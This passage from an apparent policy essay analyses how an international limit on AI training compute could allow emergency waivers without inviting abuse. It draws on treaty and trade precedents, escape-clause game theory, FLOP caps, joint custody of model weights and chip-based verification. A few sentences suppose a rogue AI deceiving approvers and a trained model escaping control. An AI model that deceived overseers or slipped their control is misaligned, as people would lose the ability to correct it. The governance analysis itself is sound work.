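Reviewing emergency waivers should be manageable because large training runs are rare, but it would be harder if the chips often blocked ordinary work. If a country's data centres ran 10,000 large scientific jobs a year and the chips misclassified 5% of them, operators would need 500 corrections. If those corrections went through the same procedure as emergency waivers, reviewers could easily miss a false emergency claim among them.

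Most of the blockchain overrides stopped a transfer, and their users could reverse a mistaken freeze by releasing the money. A compute waiver instead permits something that the other parties cannot easily undo. Under Arbitrum's arrangement, a few people can freeze assets quickly but releasing them takes weeks, so it supports an emergency power to halt training better than one to exceed the limit. For a waiver, the useful part of Arbitrum's experience is the preparation that lets approvers sign within minutes once they agree.

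## What keeps an exception from becoming the usual way to break the rule

A two-hour approval procedure helps a government with a false claim as much as one with a real emergency. The table compares how existing regimes have tried to keep their exceptions from becoming routine. All of them appeared in earlier sections except the safeguard clause in trade law, which lets a state temporarily raise tariffs when imports seriously injure one of its industries.

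| Exception | Who declares the need | Who approves | Ceiling | Expiry | Later review | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | The user's government | All parties, on expert advice | Tonnes per country | Usually one year | Yearly accounts | Fell from 16,050 tonnes to 2.85 in 20 years |
| Methyl bromide, emergencies | The user's government | Nobody beforehand | 20 tonnes | None | Experts and the next meeting | The phase-out continued |
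| Methyl bromide, quarantine | The user's government | Nobody abroad | None | None | Reports only | About 8,000 tonnes in 2024 |
| Chemical agents, protective work | Each state | Nobody abroad | 1 tonne per state | None | Inspections | No publicly known stockpile at a declared site |
| Biological agents, protective work | Each state | Nobody | None | None | No inspectors | Cover for a Soviet weapons programme |
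| Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The departing state | Nobody | None | Permanent | None agreed | North Korea left and tested a bomb |
| EU general clause | European Commission | Ministers | None | Open at first | Advisory board | Lasted almost four years |
| EU defence clause | Each government | Ministers | 1.5% of GDP a year | 2028, renewable | Commission | 19 of 19 requests approved, then widened to energy |
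| Trade law, security | Each state | Nobody | None | None | WTO panels | The United States ignored four rulings |
| Trade law, safeguards | The importing state | Nobody beforehand | What the injury requires | Temporary | Exporters could retaliate | Rarely used, while cheaper routes spread |
| Norwegian patient records | One clinician | Nobody | Part of a record, in some systems | Limited, in some systems | A log, mostly unread | 17% of record views used the general override |
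| Arbitrum's Security Council | The Council | Nine of 12 members | None | None | Public report | Spread from repairs to freezing stolen money |

Requiring approval from others has stopped few requests. EU ministers accepted every application under the defence clause, and the Montreal Protocol's parties approved at least 80% of the requested tonnage each year from 2005 to 2014. Ceilings seem to have mattered more. The chemical weapons limit has held without any foreign veto, whereas several exceptions with no ceiling grew or lasted far longer than they were needed.

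This comparison is loose because states may accept low ceilings mainly where they need little, as with nerve agents for defensive tests. Methyl bromide comes closest to a controlled test, since one treaty applied different rules to the same chemical. The quarantine exemption, which has no ceiling and requires no yearly justification, is the only one still in heavy use, although some quarantine treatments were also harder to replace.

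Later review changed little when those who used an exception faced no consequences for a bad finding. The safeguard clause is unusual because a state that used it owed compensation to the countries it harmed. Economists and political scientists have studied this feature closely.

### Why using the clause has to cost something

An escape clause lets a state suspend an obligation for a time without violating the agreement or leaving it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, use a repeated game to work out when such a clause helps. Two governments have promised each other low tariffs. In each round, unpredictable pressure from domestic industries determines how much each government would gain by raising tariffs. Each government can keep its promise, break it outright, or pay a fixed price to raise tariffs for that round only. If either government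 breaks its promise outright, cooperation ends for good.

Suppose using the clause costs 5, and a government would rather leave the agreement than pay more than 12. If it would gain 3 by raising tariffs, it keeps them low, because the clause costs more than the gain. If it would gain 9, it pays, raises tariffs and returns to cooperation in the next round. If it would gain 30, it still pays, because 5 is less than the 12 it would pay to stay in the agreement. At a price of 15, the government with 30 to gain would leave. At a price of 1, it would use the clause in all three cases, and the agreement would restrain it very little.

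The other government tolerates the use of the escape clause because it may need the clause itself one day. Nobody has to force a government to give up what the clause requires in exchange, because a government that uses the clause without doing so loses the agreement. The international body only has to confirm that the government has met the requirement.

Trade history fits the model reasonably well. Governments used the safeguard clause, which exposed them to retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which let them tax unfairly cheap imports without compensating anyone, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Many also pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits on their sales. In the trade talks that created the WTO, governments banned those limits and made the safeguard clause less burdensome by suspending exporters' right to retaliate for three years.

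Negotiators of a compute limit would therefore have to set the requirements for all its exceptions together. If an emergency waiver were hard to use and a medical exemption easy, governments would describe their emergency runs as medical. Norwegian hospital staff had a similar choice between two overrides, and they used the general one about 800 times as often as the one for emergencies.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude. A government that doesn't know what pressures it will face is more willing to sign if it can suspend its obligations for a while. It bargains less hard over the terms, because it can't tell whether it or its partner will need the clause more. The same reasoning would apply to pandemics, since no state knows where the next one will start.

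Arms control treaties seldom allow a temporary escape, as Rosendorff and Milner note, but many allow withdrawal. The two scholars suggest that escapes are rare because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another explanation seems at least as important for compute. A tariff stops doing harm when the government removes it, but a weapon built during a temporary escape still exists afterwards, as would a model trained during one.

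### A price that only honest users will pay

In the trade model, any government that pays may use the clause, whatever its reasons. A compute agreement also has to separate real emergencies from false claims, and a short extension of the model shows when a price can do this. Let G be the value of a waiver to an honest user, g its value to a false claimant, c the cost of invoking the clause, d the chance that the other parties expose a false claim, and S the penalty they then impose.

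An honest user gains G − c, so it applies only if c is less than G. A false claimant gains g − c − dS on average, so it stays away only if c is greater than g − dS. A price works only if it meets both conditions:

g − dS < c < G

If an exception is worth G = 10 to an honest user and g = 8 to a false claimant, and the false claimant has a d = 0.5 chance of being caught and penalized S = 6, the expected penalty is 3. An application cost above 5 then deters the false claimant, and a cost below 10 still lets the honest user apply. At a cost of 7, the honest user gains 3 and the false claimant loses 2 on average.

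If a false claim is worth 20 and nothing else changes, only a cost above 17 would deter it. The honest user will accept at most 10, so no cost can deter the false claim without also deterring the honest user. Even if the other parties exposed every false claim, the cost would still have to exceed 14.

A larger penalty S could help, but the other parties may also punish an honest user by mistake. If this happens 10% of the time, the honest user applies only when the cost c is below G − 0.1S. With a penalty of 40, the false claimant's expected penalty is 20, which cancels its whole gain, so any positive cost below 6 works. In practice, it would be hard to impose a penalty worth four times the value of a real emergency on a major power that has just trained a better model. The WTO could not impose a much smaller penalty on the United States.

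A false claim can be worth more to one applicant than an honest claim is to another. Brazil might value a virus model at 10 and have little military use for it, while a great power might value a head start at 20. If the great power also had a real emergency worth 10, the waiver would be worth 30 to it. A price between 17 and 30 would separate the great power's honest claims from its false ones, but it would exceed what the waiver is worth to Brazil. The price should therefore rise with the harm to other parties, as compensation did under the safeguard clause.

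The size of g also depends on what governments believe about AI. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. A government that agrees may gain nothing from a false claim that takes it close to superintelligence, because it would share the danger. It might still gain from a run moderately above the limit that improved its hacking tools at little risk to itself. The temptation to cheat may therefore be greatest for medium-sized exceptions.

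A fee would do little to deter governments from seeking waivers. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 H100s cost about $14 million for 30 days, and few governments would notice even a large multiple of that. The applicant could instead be required to give up computation after the emergency, for example ten chip-hours for each one it used under the waiver. For the same 30 days of use, a country with a million chips would have to switch them all off for three days, while a country with 20,000 would have to do so for 150 days. The parties would therefore have to adjust the rate to the size of the applicant's fleet.

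### What thirty days of training leaves behind

An emergency waiver whose only limit was thirty days, the length of the Director-General's temporary changes under the MIRI draft, would allow far more computation than most emergencies need. In that time, 10,000 H100s can perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 26 times the banned amount and more than eight times what the pandemic model needs. With 100,000 chips, the total would be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so an end date alone favours whoever owns the most hardware.

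The waiver would expire after thirty days, but the lead would last much longer. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, rivals held to 10^24 FLOP would need about three years to match a model trained with 26 times as much. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, which would slow those rivals further. The pandemic model, at three times the limit, would be only about one year ahead.

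Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a dangerous model exists, partly because if a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, an agreement has to control inference as well as training. Controlling inference requires more invasive checks, so one exception that produced such a model could force the parties to monitor a much wider range of ordinary computing.

Even deleting the model would not remove everything the government gained from it. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. In the earlier cyber defence example, 10,000 H100s produced 5 million tokens per second, or about 430 billion in a day. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on all of them would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval under the draft. The smaller model would be much weaker than the original, but might keep some specialised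 skill, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw. The government would also still know about any flaws the large model had already found.

### Capping the total and naming the workload

A FLOP budget limits the advantage more reliably than an end date. Suppose the value of a false claim is proportional to the length of the lead, and a waiver that gives a three-year lead is worth 20. A budget of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which gives a one-year lead, reduces that value to about 6.7. With the same expected penalty of 3, any cost between 3.7 and 10 now works, whereas no cost worked without the cap.

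Capability may not rise smoothly with computation, because a small increase in computation could give a model an important new ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. The parties would also have to count repeated waivers towards one total, so that a government could not train a large model in several permitted stages.

A waiver can also name the workload's code, data and chips. A chip can check that the code and data files match the ones the approvers signed. These restrictions reduce what someone can gain from a false claim. For example, a model trained only on DNA is much less useful in a conflict than a general-purpose model. They should also make a false claim more likely to be exposed, because inspectors know exactly what they ought to find.

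Developers often have to change a run once it has begun. The MIRI draft therefore lets its technical body approve a set of small modifications in advance. The same body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. An emergency waiver could copy both provisions. The first would spare engineers a new round of signatures after every software error.

Naming the workload helps much less with a defensive model. Even an accurate description of the run would do little to reduce g, because the model's skills would also help an attacker.

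### Keeping the weights out of one government's hands

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can ask for copies of a model both during and after training. Other governments could use such a copy to check what the applicant has trained, but the applicant would still have the original. Joint custody goes further by keeping the weights encrypted in a monitored facility, where nobody can use them without the other custodians' agreement.

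Rivals would have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a version of the guarantee processor, with all data passing through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own sealed enclosure, one inside the other, so that neither would have to trust the other's work. As an illustration, they suppose that this duplication raises the expense from 5% to 10% of the cost of the system. That increase would be easy to justify for one emergency facility.

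Custody has to begin before training does, because an applicant that ever holds the model's weights unencrypted can delete the official copy in front of inspectors and keep another. No inspection can prove that a copy doesn't exist. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive.

The facility could also limit how much data leaves it. At one gigabyte a day, sending out the model's weights would take 200 days, while a coronavirus genome of 30,000 letters would use a tiny fraction of the daily limit. This suits vaccine research, where the useful result is small, but it would not work for a defensive model that had to run on thousands of damaged networks.

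Under joint custody, a custodian could also refuse to unlock the weights during the emergency, so the parties should agree on permitted uses before training starts. For a pandemic model, the custodians might approve all work on the named virus for a year and require a new decision for anything else. The equipment could erase its keys when the permission ended, so that even a copy of the encrypted weights would be useless.

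### Equal rights for rivals

A waiver gives no head start if rivals receive the same benefit. The parties could raise the limit for everyone or give everyone access to the new model. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to put a model on other states' chips so that those states could use it privately but not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The owner could not withdraw access later but might charge a market price for it.

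An agreement may be impossible without equal treatment. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Repeated emergency waivers that mostly helped American companies could create the same inequality that China had refused to accept in negotiations.

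An exception that gives both sides the same permission can still benefit one more than the other. If both may train freely for thirty days, the side with ten times as many chips can do ten times as much training. A shared FLOP budget is fairer, though the side with better algorithms still gains more. Giving both sides access to one jointly controlled model comes closest to equal benefit and avoids a second dangerous training run.

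Sharing the model with more governments removes most of the problem if the main danger is a rival's advantage. But it doesn't make the model itself safer, and it adds to the risk that the model escapes or helps someone design a virus.

### Expiry, waiting periods and review

Under expiry by default, the limit returns unless the parties act to extend the waiver. This is easy to build into chips, and it means a veto ends the waiver instead of prolonging it. A party that could block the original waiver can also block its renewal, so supporters have to persuade it again. The rule works poorly if every voter benefits from the extension, as in the EU after 2020. Requiring the consent of a party that doesn't use the waiver would help, if there is such a party.

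The parties could also limit how soon a state may use an exception again. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study escape clauses when each government has private information about the pressure it faces. They find that states can be better off if a government that has used the clause for some period must wait equally long before using it again. Because using the clause now makes it unavailable for a while, the government has a reason to save it for serious trouble. World trade law has a similar rule for safeguards.

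A thirty-day wait after a thirty-day waiver would be far too short for AI, since the lead gained during the waiver could last three years. But a three-year wait could leave a country helpless in a second real emergency. A better rule might keep the exception available but require more signatures, or impose a heavier burden, for each further use.

Later review makes misuse of an exception more likely to be exposed, provided that reviewers can still see what happened. The chips would need to preserve their logs, and the laboratory would need to keep the training data and intermediate versions of the model under seal. Reviewers should compare the training run with the stated emergency. If a government said it needed a vaccine model, reviewers could check whether the laboratory tested any of the model's designs and what else people had used the model for.

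The parties can make the penalty more credible by collecting a deposit. An applicant might place some of its chips under a licence that other governments could refuse to renew if reviewers found its claim false. This avoids the problem of the steel tariffs, where the other countries won their case but could not enforce the result. But the deposit would also give the governments that control the licence a reason to find fault with the claim, so the review panel should include people with no stake in the deposit.

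Reviewing a run afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe, so it suits only capped runs. The parties would need to be confident that a much larger run was safe before it started, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict a new AI system's capabilities before training it.

### The case for no exceptions

One argument for an absolute limit is that approvers may correctly judge that an emergency is real and still permit a training run that nobody can control. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence must not be created even once, although their own draft allows exceptions. Small risks also accumulate. If, for illustration, each run allowed as an exception had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 runs would be about 18%.

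An absolute rule also removes the office that a rogue AI might deceive and the procedure through which a government might pressure its rivals. States would have no exception to widen year by year. They might prepare better too, knowing that no waiver was coming. Most pandemic research could continue with existing models and small training runs.

But a rule without exceptions can still fail. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an escape clause with too high a penalty for using it has the same effect as no clause. The agreement looks strict until a large enough shock leads a government to leave it. Under a compute limit, that government might instead try to defeat the controls on its chips, and it would have a strong motive to prepare for this in secret.

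How long the limit lasts therefore matters a great deal. If each year carries a 5% chance of an emergency that only a forbidden run could resolve, the chance of at least one is about 10% over two years and 79% over 30. An absolute rule suits a short pause like Buterin's much better than a lasting agreement.

### The case for jointly approved exceptions

Joint approval lets the parties consider facts that a fixed rule cannot anticipate. They can ask whether an existing model would be enough. They can also reduce the compute budget, require custody, and agree on who receives the results. If a pandemic or a rogue AI threatens them all, they all have a reason to act quickly. A waiver also gives a government in trouble an alternative to leaving the agreement.

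A dispute about a waiver need not disrupt existing AI services. Aarne and Petrie suggest that approvers might hold a veto over chips used for AI research, while chips used to run existing models follow permanent rules that prevent research. Hospitals and power companies would keep their AI services while governments argued about a new training run. An approver would also have less power to demand unrelated concessions.

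This position is strongest for requests that are small, specific and medical. A compute budget of a few times the limit, a named dataset and joint custody could together make a false claim not worth making. The approvers would then have good reason to let technical staff decide, with a short deadline for objections.

It is weakest when one approver accuses another, because of the problem described earlier with the accused state's veto. None of the remedies above solves this, because the accuser wants the military capability that makes g large.

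### The case for verification without automatic refusal

Under verification, chips report large training runs but don't block them, so a government with a real emergency can start one at once and repair trust afterwards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a violation, a state could accept more transparency and more intrusive inspections for a time. They think recovery is possible if the violation has not created too large an advantage.

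Verification also reduces what a state can gain by falsely claiming an exception, because its rivals' chips can still exceed the limit. Suppose a state begins a forbidden run, and a rival with as many chips notices after one day and starts its own run two days later. The first state has a three-day lead, which could be far longer if the rival's chips were blocked from training.

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. These brakes could include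 automatic limits, but governments could also apply them through inspectors and sanctions.

The approach depends on fast detection and on rivals that can respond. A small state could not match a great power's run, and nobody could match a run on hidden chips if it finished before being detected.

Matching a violator restores the balance between governments, but it creates a second forbidden model. People who mainly fear a rival's head start can accept this, but those who mainly fear losing control of AI have much more reason to prefer chips that block runs above the limit, because in their view each additional run makes the situation worse, whoever started first. The parties could partly accommodate both views by having chips only report runs slightly above the limit and block those far above it, though they would still have to agree on where to set the second threshold.
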